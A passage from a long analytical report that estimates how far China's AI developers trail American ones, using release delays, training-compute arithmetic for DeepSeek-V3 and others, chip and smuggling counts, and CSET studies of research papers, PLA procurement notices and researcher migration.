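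The release delay in the formula is therefore measured for a country's developers as a group, from the day the first of them has a capability to the day any of them releases a model with it. Anthropic's staff got Mythos in February and GPT-5.5 came out in late April, so the American delay for this kind of programming was about two months, even though Anthropic kept Mythos restricted. The figure could be somewhat off, since the February version of Mythos may have been weaker than the one CAISI tested, or OpenAI may have had GPT-5.5 internally before then.

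In exploit writing, however, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points, and including it nearly doubles the gap with GLM-5.2. The delay for this skill was probably longer than for rewriting programs, and it was longer still for ordinary users, because CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with its outer safeguards off. On the hacking challenges, Mythos scored below GPT-5.5, so including it makes no difference. A single correction for unreleased models would therefore be too large for some skills and too small for others.

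### Chinese release delays

Many Chinese developers sell access to a model before they publish its weights, so a model can have two release dates. When Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, for example, Moonshot had not yet published the weights. It had promised them by 4 November, according to the Chinese news site IT之家. Comparisons of capability should use the date of paid access, because outsiders can test the model from then on. The date the weights are published matters more for questions about misuse.

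As with Mythos, the effect depends on the test. K3.1 Pro was 14 points ahead of the best downloadable models on the overall index, but it scored lower than DeepSeek's downloadable V4.1 Flash on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, 25.5% to 28%.

Some Chinese models are never available to download. Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, as a service without publishing the weights. A study that compares open-weight models with closed ones would omit such a model from the Chinese side, and if that model were China's best, the study would overstate China's lag.

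Neither kind of release date shows when a developer first had a capability, and there is much less evidence about that for China than for the United States. ChinaTalk's view is that Chinese laboratories rush their models out. Moonshot's habit of opening a service before the weights are ready fits that view, but a company could do this even after testing the model privately for months. Reuters reported that Z.ai delayed releases after losing access to rented chips, which suggests that some Chinese delays have grown. The public lag overstated Z.ai's internal lag if a finished model was waiting for chips to serve it, but not if the shortage delayed training.

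The existence of models built only for the Chinese state is conjecture, and tests of released models can neither reveal one nor rule it out. A large one would still need chips, so an estimate of available computing power can put an upper bound on how strong it might be. Stating the possibility of such a model separately is better than adding a month or two to the central estimate, because the added months would look like a measurement.

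### What narrows the uncertainty

A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, can show how long the model was in internal use before release if it gives the date that use began. Anthropic's card for Mythos gives the day staff received the model. OpenAI's card for Astra explains the steps before internal use in some detail but dates that use only to "weeks before launch," which could mean three weeks or ten.

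Outside evaluators with early access can report when they received a model. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. UK AISI used its access to measure how well Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though contamination may have inflated the result. UK AISI had limited testing time, and it plotted the results by public release date. If evaluators also published the date they received each model, outsiders would have a firm minimum for the delay before release.

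The law gives the public less information about unreleased models. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. They could help an official who knows what to look for, but a developer can describe a model's risks without saying when the model reached a given level of skill. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a developer uses only for its own research.

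Anthropic goes further in its voluntary safety policy, where it promises risk reports on internal models that pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. That version of the policy took effect on 24 February, the day Mythos became available to staff. The public still learned of Mythos from a leak, 12 days before the announcement. On 26 March, according to Fortune's reporting as relayed by DataLearnerAI, outsiders found draft blog posts that Anthropic had left publicly accessible. The drafts included the company's claim that the model was far ahead of all others in cyber capability. Such drafts are good evidence that a model exists, but they are poor evidence of its strength because a company writes them to promote its product.

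Later documents often fill in earlier dates, especially when read together. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. A week later it wrote that its new mathematics model had been in training since 28 August. The two may well be the same run, although OpenAI doesn't say so. If they are, some of the model's training could have happened before 28 August. An analyst should record the shared date as a fact and the link between the runs as a guess, then revisit both if OpenAI releases the model with a fuller history.

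### Whether competition keeps delays short

The usual argument for making only a small correction for unreleased models is that a company that holds back its best model loses sales and may be overtaken by a rival. This pressure was strong in 2026. On 27 October Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' index with 58. By late November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead and lost it to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. A model scoring 58, enough to tie for the lead in October, would have been seven points behind a month later.

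However, competition didn't prevent the delays described above. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one stage of training for models it meant to release. It also said that new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activities. The company then cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals kept releasing models. Commercial pressure makes a long delay expensive, but a company may accept the expense if it thinks a release would be dangerous.

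Competition also pushes companies to release products more than it pushes them to release particular skills. OpenAI could sell Astra to businesses for office work and programming while limiting its hacking functions, so it gave up only part of the revenue. The argument from competition is therefore fairly convincing for general-purpose capability but weak for cyber and biological skills, which are often the ones that matter most to a defence ministry.

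Even for general-purpose models, the pressure to release could disappear. If the leading companies agreed to wait together, as the calls for a slower pace in September 2026 implied, none would lose customers to the others by waiting. A company far enough ahead could also wait without an agreement. A developer might also hold back a model that was more valuable inside the company than on the market. According to Axios, OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. If such work greatly speeds up development of the next model, a developer might prefer to use scarce chips for its own research and sell access to something weaker.

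A government could also remove the commercial pressure to release a model by paying for exclusive use of it or forbidding its release. Laboratories that depend on state funding already need customers less. The commercial argument therefore applies to Moonshot, which sells its models, but hardly at all to a Chinese military laboratory.

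## Estimating training compute and cost

A developer can keep a finished model secret, but training a large one still takes thousands of chips running for weeks. An estimate of that computing work therefore gives some idea of what a rival could build, including models it hasn't released. For many Chinese models, the estimate takes one line of arithmetic because the developers publish the necessary numbers.

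### From a technical report to training compute

During training, a language model reads text and tries to predict each next token. For every token, each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much work. That adds four operations, so

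training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

This is the derivation in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to its methods. The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters among many small networks and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 is one of these. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

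6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An analyst who put in all 671 billion parameters would get a result 18 times too high.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) counts 250 billion operations per token, whereas the formula gives 222 billion (6 × 37 billion). The higher count brings the total to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, while Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10^24. These differences are small compared with the gaps between developers, which are often tenfold or more.

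### Whether the claimed chip time is plausible

DeepSeek reported that the training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with export controls. Dividing the compute by the time gives the speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10^24 FLOP / (2.788 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second

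The H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, so DeepSeek would have achieved about 33% of that. Chips in a large cluster never reach their peak, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range, so DeepSeek's claim is ordinary.

The percentage depends on the type of arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit numbers, which about doubles the chip's peak speed. 3.3 × 10^14 is 17% of that higher peak. Since some calculations stayed at higher precision, a fair figure is between 17% and 33%. The claim would be physically impossible only if DeepSeek had reported fewer than about 460,000 GPU-hours.

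Zhao and colleagues also reported that the cluster's 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main stage of training, which also comes to 54 days on 2,048 chips.

All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the account is internally consistent. Outsiders can check the parameter counts in the published weights, but not the number of tokens or hours. If DeepSeek had used twice the hours it reported, its chips would have run at 17% of their 16-bit peak, which would be poor but possible. The check can therefore expose an implausibly low claim, but it would miss a moderate understatement.

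### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and got $5.576 million. After its R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025, many people took this figure for the cost of building a leading AI system.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from text, accounts for $5.328 million of DeepSeek-V3's reported $5.576 million training cost. Teaching the model to handle longer texts cost $238,000, and post-training, which refines its behaviour, cost $10,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. The total also leaves out salaries, any failed runs before the official one, and the price of buying the chips.

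In *Written Testimony* to the House Science Committee, Allen called it unfair to compare this figure with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies spend on development. He is right that the figure leaves out experiments. He also said that it excludes post-training, but DeepSeek's own cost table lists $10,000 for that. However, this amount can hardly include the cost of making the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason.

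Fuller cost estimates depend on other assumptions. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), Ryan Cunningham suggests that a final run may use a fifth or less of a development program's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, includes two batches of H100s worth about $25,000 a chip. The table applies both figures to V3.

| Amount | What it would pay for | What it depends on |
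|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | V3's official training run | DeepSeek's reported hours and assumed rent |
| At least $28 million | All the computing behind V3 | Cunningham's general share, applied to V3 |
| About $51 million | Buying the 2,048 chips | The H100 price in two smuggling cases |

None of these three figures is the company's total spending. They all exclude staff, and the purchase price covers chips that DeepSeek could also use for other models. An estimate of total spending would depend mostly on how many chips DeepSeek owned, which can't be inferred from V3's GPU-hours.

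For a fairer comparison, an analyst can price an American model the same way. DeepSeek judged V3 comparable to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six months earlier and for which Epoch AI estimates 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, that would cost about $46 million. V3 therefore seems to have needed about an eighth of the compute, which is a large saving but much smaller than the gap between $5 million and hundreds of millions. The estimate for Claude is very rough, so the real ratio could be well above or below eight.

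### Estimates without a full technical report

If a developer doesn't publish its token count, analysts may still know what hardware it used. The calculation is then

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the peak that the chips actually reach. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. With a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, Epoch AI gets 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It prefers to count operations when it can, because utilisation is usually a guess.

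Small disclosures can help identify the hardware. The Chinese company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. It didn't name them, but mentioned that they had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham therefore ruled out Huawei's newer Ascend chips, which have at least 112 gigabytes, and settled on the Ascend 910B, which has 64, or a similar chip. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 35 trillion tokens, so training required about 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of these chips could do that in about 33 days, so the training run Meituan described is feasible.

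For Kimi K3, Moonshot disclosed 104 billion active parameters but no token count. Cunningham used LongCat's count of 35 trillion tokens instead and estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the 2.2 × 10^25 that the simple formula gives. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens, the true figure is twice as high.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the score of the model in question. This overestimates the compute of an unusually efficient developer. An analyst who matched DeepSeek's V3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way might have estimated eight times the compute DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI reduces the error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. An estimate made from scores also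 can't serve as independent evidence of capability, because it adds nothing to what the scores already showed.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be. The ranges below are 90% intervals, calculated from the grades.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Grade | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Confident (within 3 times) | 1.1 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely (within 10 times) | 4.2 × 10^23 to 4.2 × 10^25 |
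| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative (within 31 times) | 4.8 × 10^23 to 4.7 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative (within 31 times) | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27 |

In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, the compute estimates for most of the leading Chinese open-weight models are graded Confident or Likely, while the compute of most recent Claude and Gemini models is listed as unknown. Analysts therefore often know the training compute of the trailing Chinese models better than that of the leading American ones. The compute of closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max is about as hard to estimate as that of American models.

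### Counting a country's chips

The compute used to train a past model doesn't show how much its developer has for the next one, so analysts also try to count chips, usually in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip with half the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic counts as half an H100.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, and reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Customs records can also expose hidden trade when two countries' figures disagree. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though differences in how the two countries classify goods might explain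 part of it.

Epoch AI estimated the total amount of smuggled compute in two ways. It first took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales per seller. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

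The result is close to earlier estimates, but the estimates aren't independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers on that study, and ChinaTalk based its estimate on the CNAS figure.

China's total stock of AI chips is proportionally less uncertain than the number smuggled in. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, while the top of the smuggling estimate is more than five times its bottom.

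Analysts can also trace data centers through building permits and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assesses one in Inner Mongolia using satellite images, company disclosures, and a model of how much power its cooling equipment can support. It estimates that the chips and their servers can draw 170 megawatts and that the chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the United States.

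The amount of computing a given power supply can support depends heavily on the type of chip. Huawei's chips at Horinger need about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia's H100 servers need about 1.3. An analyst who saw the same cooling equipment but assumed the site used H100s would estimate about 133,000 H100-equivalents, which is two-thirds too many.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 99 times.

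### What an estimate of compute can predict

Chip numbers limit the next large training run. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for a run the size of Kimi K3's, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and breakdowns. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could in theory finish in five days. A developer with the Nvidia chips could also try many more designs before choosing one, and such experiments may use most of a program's compute.

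Chips also determine how many copies of a finished model a country can run, and how fast, so two countries with equally good models but very different numbers of chips would not be equally dangerous. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) considers the number and speed of copies important in a race or a war. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That would be enough for 31,000 to 48,000 simulated attacks a day at UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens each.

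### Where the prediction fails

More training compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, nearly ninety times as much as DeepSeek used for R1. The two models came out within a month of each other and scored almost the same on the ECI. This is partly because R1, unlike the tested version of Grok 3, reasons at length before it answers, which raises its score without much extra training. But an analyst who ranked the two companies by training compute would still have badly underestimated DeepSeek.

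A model's design also affects how much compute it needs. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 needs about a tenth as many operations per token as Meta's Llama 405B, an older design that uses all its parameters for every token. Even without enough chips for large runs, developers can improve an existing model through more post-training alone. DeepSeek updated V4 Flash this way in July 2026, and by its own account the new version beat the preview of the larger V4 Pro on several benchmarks.

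Rented capacity abroad causes a different error. Customs data count a chip in Malaysia as Malaysian even if a Chinese company trains its models on it, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented computing. Adding up the chips inside China therefore understates the computing power Moonshot could use. But renters can lose access much faster than owners.

Analysts can underestimate or overestimate the training compute that China's domestic chips provide. LongCat shows that a Chinese company can complete a large training run without Nvidia chips, so counting only imported chips gives too low an estimate. But counting Huawei's chips at their peak speed overstates their training performance. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 equals three to five Huawei Ascend chips in raw speed and inference, but eight to ten in training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West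 on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

### The delayed Chinese models of November 2026

Chip access should be a leading indicator, because losing chips should delay a developer's models before any benchmark shows it falling behind. One possible test is the delay at Z.ai, which Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, blamed on reduced access to advanced chips.

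The Reuters article, reprinted in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, supports a weaker conclusion. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation and said that new limits on rented computing could push the release into early 2027 or later.

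The dates also make the rule an unlikely main cause. It took effect on 19 November, a week before the Reuters report, and operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Some data centers may have turned Chinese customers away early, but the Reuters report doesn't show that this delayed GLM-5.5. The delay therefore doesn't yet confirm that chip access predicts releases.

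The rule could still have a large effect. It applies to computing arrangements above roughly 750 H100s. At that threshold, 750 chips running at the speed DeepSeek got from its own could pretrain V3 in about five months but would need about three years for a run the size of K3's. A developer limited to that capacity could keep refining its existing models but couldn't train a new flagship model in any useful time.

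Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution drew a similar distinction in comments to VOA. He expects the safeguards against distillation to slow minor updates soon, and the limits on rented chips to slow the large training runs behind flagship models. Z.ai's releases so far don't fit this prediction neatly. It released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model, while the safeguards reportedly helped delay its flagship. But flagships also need post-training, so Chan could still be right about the effect of the chip limits.

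Moonshot will provide a better test because it prefers to rent its chips abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next would normally come around January 2027. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Kimi K4 might now slip to mid-2027, and that the usual six months between releases could become 12 or more if Moonshot lost all its foreign computing. If the gap grew to 12 months, the average wait for Moonshot's next release would rise from three months to six. That would add three months to China's average lag, assuming Moonshot remains China's strongest developer and its new models are as far behind American ones at release as before.

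Even a late K4 wouldn't prove that chips caused the delay, since the safeguards against distillation have also hurt Moonshot's development. Anonymous insiders may also prefer to blame Washington for problems with their own engineering. Comparing companies would help. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on its chips. If the rental rule matters most, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than the other two in 2027. If all four slow down about equally, the safeguards against distillation are the more likely cause.

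## Reading papers, hiring and procurement notices

Analysts read papers, government plans, company websites, job advertisements and tenders to learn what a rival's researchers are working on, which of its companies matter and what its army wants to buy. Chip counts put a rough limit on what the rival can train but don't show any of this. Much of the published research on China that uses these sources comes from CSET at Georgetown University.

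### Research papers

CSET's Map of Science sorts research papers into clusters, so an analyst can see which are growing and who is working in them. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* describes the original map, for which software grouped papers by citations alone, so that papers in a cluster cite one another more than they cite papers elsewhere. Nobody has to choose keywords in advance, which helps with new lines of research that don't have a settled name yet.

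CSET's *Coloring the Map of Science* explains that clusters made this way have no labels, so analysts often described each one by its dominant kind of research. The current map has nearly 92,000 clusters and also groups papers by the similarity of their text, according to *Big changes to the Map of Science* from the Emerging Technology Observatory, CSET's public data project. Some clusters still have no single topic, and a specialist may find papers on one subject spread across many clusters.

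The map also shows only one point in time. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* warns that papers can change clusters when CSET generates new clusters. An analyst who finds Chinese institutions leading a cluster today can't look up the same cluster in an older version of the map to see when they took the lead.

If Chinese institutions wrote half the papers in a fast-growing cluster on sonar, an analyst could fairly conclude that they were putting a lot of work into sonar, but not that their sonar was better than anyone else's. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* looks in Chinese papers for work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as software that matches or exceeds human ability on most tasks. Most of the papers concerned routine applications, but enough of them dealt with possible precursors of AGI for CSET to judge that China's stated aim is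 genuine. As with sonar, this finding doesn't show how far the work has progressed.

### Official plans and one institute

Plans and speeches are more direct evidence of what the Chinese state wants, provided the reader knows how officials use their terms. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is now a top priority for the Communist Party's technology planners. The significance of that depends on how AGI is defined. CSET's *China’s Advanced AI Research* describes the Chinese goal more loosely than the usual definition, as software that can handle new situations with greater autonomy and may or may not resemble human intelligence. A ministry could reach that goal with much weaker systems than AGI as usually defined.

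Counting how often a phrase appears in translated documents can also mislead. Beijing has long used the term "military-civil fusion" for bringing civilian firms and universities into defence work. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, note that Beijing now uses the term less in public, although its goals haven't changed. An analyst who relied on the count would wrongly conclude that the policy was fading.

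CSET has also used published material to describe the goals, structure, methods and staff of a single organisation, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Beijing's city government and China's science ministry backed its founding in 2020, and CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* calls it the only Chinese laboratory to embrace AGI openly as its sole mission. Many of its staff trained in the United States or China under well-known researchers, and its director, Zhu Songchun, came from the University of California, Los Angeles. In declarations to state bodies, which he had good reason to impress, Zhu has compared the project to "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

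CSET's study found that BIGAI had chosen not to build very large language models, yet China's strongest models are large language models from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. An analyst who ranked Chinese programs by how openly they aimed at AGI would have put BIGAI first and could have paid too little attention to those companies. BIGAI's approach may still succeed, but analysts can't measure how close it is from its public record.

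### Finding the companies

Analysts who want to know which companies work on AI usually start by searching a commercial database for an AI label. In *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* (2021), Arnold, Boisson and colleagues tested how much this misses. They collected 235,000 Chinese-language documents, mostly from 2017 to 2020, nearly half of them from the technology news site 36Kr. One language model picked out the names of organisations, and another picked out sentences that described an organisation as involved in AI. This produced about 30,000 names, and Chinese-speaking reviewers checked 3,156 of the more promising ones.

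Only 888 were distinct companies. Two leading databases, Crunchbase and PEData, together contained 857 of these (97%), but labelled or described just 184 (21%) as working on AI.

Arnold and colleagues checked a random sample of 40 of the other 704 firms and found that 28 did meaningful AI work, while 12 were correctly unlabeled. If that share holds for all 704, the databases failed to label about 490 AI firms, though with such a small sample the number could be anywhere from about 380 to 580. If it was 490, a search by label would have found only about a quarter of the AI firms in the group.

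The unlabelled firms matter less for estimating frontier capability than one would expect from their number. One made a television with voice control, and another made electric cars. Arnold and colleagues counted firms with any involvement in AI, so an analyst can use their method to see how widely Chinese industry uses AI and to find obscure suppliers, but not to identify which firms could train a leading model.

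### What the Chinese military asks for

CSET's most detailed study of military AI has the same problem of breadth. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 unclassified requests for proposal that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. In each request, a military body describes something it wants and invites companies to bid.

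To find the AI-related requests in a larger collection, they reused the method McFaul and colleagues had developed for contract awards. Software first searched the documents for words connected with AI. A second keyword list, applied to the titles, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then each classified documents as AI-related or not. When the two results differed, a person decided.

This works badly when the keywords and the model make the same mistake. The title keywords include "data", "server" and "analysis". The model's definition covers hardware that may enable AI and any collection or processing of data, and excludes only medical systems. A tender for ordinary servers that mentioned the Internet of Things could therefore pass every stage without anyone reading it. The 9,000 are better described as requests that might involve AI.

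GPT-4.1-mini also translated the requests and extracted their details, and the researchers checked part of its work. They then read a large subset of the requests themselves, consulting the Chinese originals, and focused on command, intelligence, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and targeting. They left most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later reports.

The requests they describe are often very specific:

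- software to forecast unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data;
- a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles;
- tools that recognise submarines from sonar data, and algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit;
- a deepfake system with a searchable library of video, sound, images and text in at least ten languages;
- portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet;
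- cameras that can recognise people wearing masks.

Probasco and colleagues see a particular emphasis on countering American strengths at sea and in space. They did not count requests by task, because many are vague or cover several tasks. That avoids false precision, but readers can't tell whether an "emphasis" consists of 50 requests or 500.

Some of the interpretations are also uncertain. In the requests about space, the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor detects, and an "algorithm" may be ordinary orbital mechanics. Probasco and colleagues usually included such doubtful cases, so their account probably overstates both the role of AI and the military purpose of the requests. In one request for software to test encryption, they take the word MISTY to refer to a standard that Japan's government used until 2013, and suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted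 messages. That is possible, but a general test of encryption methods might include an old standard anyway.

### From a request to a capability

A procurement notice shows what a military wants to buy. The military still has to choose a supplier, receive a working product and train people to use it.

| Stage | Evidence in CSET's two studies, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|
| The PLA asks for a system | More than 9,000 requests |
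| A supplier wins a contract | 2,857 award notices |
| The supplier delivers something that works | None |
| Military units use it | None |

CSET did not match the 2,857 awards to the 9,000 requests, so the ratio does not show that about a third of the requests led to contracts. The requests include early announcements of what the PLA intends to buy as well as open tenders, so one project may appear twice. Some of the awards probably belong to requests from before 2023, and the PLA may never have published other awards.

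The contracts are mostly small. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That is less than a twentieth of what DeepSeek reported for V3's training run, so a typical contract could pay for an application or a prototype but not for a new frontier model. Many of the requests allow only three to six months for the work. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many ideas and doesn't expect all of them to succeed.

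Award notices name the suppliers, which the requests can't do. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, although state firms and research institutions made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners. This classification relies on what companies disclose about themselves, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the apparently private ones have hidden or informal ties to the state.

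Their evidence of growth is weaker. Award notices rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They report this as a 16% increase, but it is 20%. The comparison covers only two years, and the keywords are so broad that the increase could include a good deal of ordinary computing.

The requests most relevant to how the PLA uses public models are those in which buyers ask suppliers to deploy DeepSeek's. They show that some military buyers thought an open-weight model was good enough to install, which a benchmark can't show. In other requests, buyers ask for Nvidia and AMD chips. Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser export controls would help the PLA, and CSET returned to the subject in *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). The requests are good evidence that buyers preferred American chips, but they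 don't show that the buyers got them or how much worse Chinese chips would have been for the job.

Outsiders can't check these readings against the originals. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because the documents are sensitive. They do invite readers to contact them about sources.

### Hiring and moves between countries

If a Chinese laboratory advertised for engineers to move its training software to Huawei's chips, an analyst might infer that it planned to rely less on Nvidia. Ten such advertisements over several months would be stronger evidence than one, because a single advertisement may only be meant to replace someone who left. The advertisements would not show whether the laboratory found the people it needed.

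Researchers' career moves are firmer evidence because they have already happened. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked or studied at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

The 100 Chinese researchers in America came from a random sample of conference papers and were not the 100 best. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's research arm, built its Global AI Talent Tracker from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 175 papers from the 2019 conference, with 675 authors. Of the 675, 100 were at American institutions and had taken their first degree in China, which served as a rough proxy for origin. MacroPolo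 (2020) regards authors accepted at the conference as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers.

With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could be between about 79% and 92%. The uncertainty is a little greater than that because co-authors may make similar decisions. The result fits an earlier finding in CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. That study's data ended in 2018, so the newer result is evidence that worsening relations had not driven most of this group away.

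Other figures seem to contradict it. ICAS's *Coming Home* reports that about 900 scientists left the United States in 2010, 48% of them for China, and about 2,600 left in 2021, 67% of them for China. The number going to China roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760. But these figures cover many fields besides AI, and they count the scientists who left without giving the total number who could have left. If the number of Chinese scientists in America also grew, departures could rise a lot while most people stayed.

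A rival's capability also depends on who leaves. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023. Stay rates give him the same weight as a researcher who returned to a teaching post, so an analyst interested in frontier models should follow leading individuals as well as percentages.

The stay rate also leaves out people who never went abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang report that researchers of Chinese origin rose from 29% of authors at the 2019 conference to nearly half of the 2022 sample, and that more of them were choosing to stay in China. America could keep 87% of an older generation of researchers and still lose its advantage if fewer researchers from the next generation came.

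### Whether activity and ambition predict ability

Critics say that counts of papers and patents measure how much research a country does, which may have little to do with how good its best models are. The conference data allow a rough test. In 2019, American institutions had 59% of the sampled authors and Chinese ones 11%, a ratio of more than five to one. By 2022 the shares were 42% and 28%, or 1.5 to one. About a year and a half later, in May 2024, China was 14 months behind on Epoch AI's index, a larger gap than the authorship shares would have suggested.

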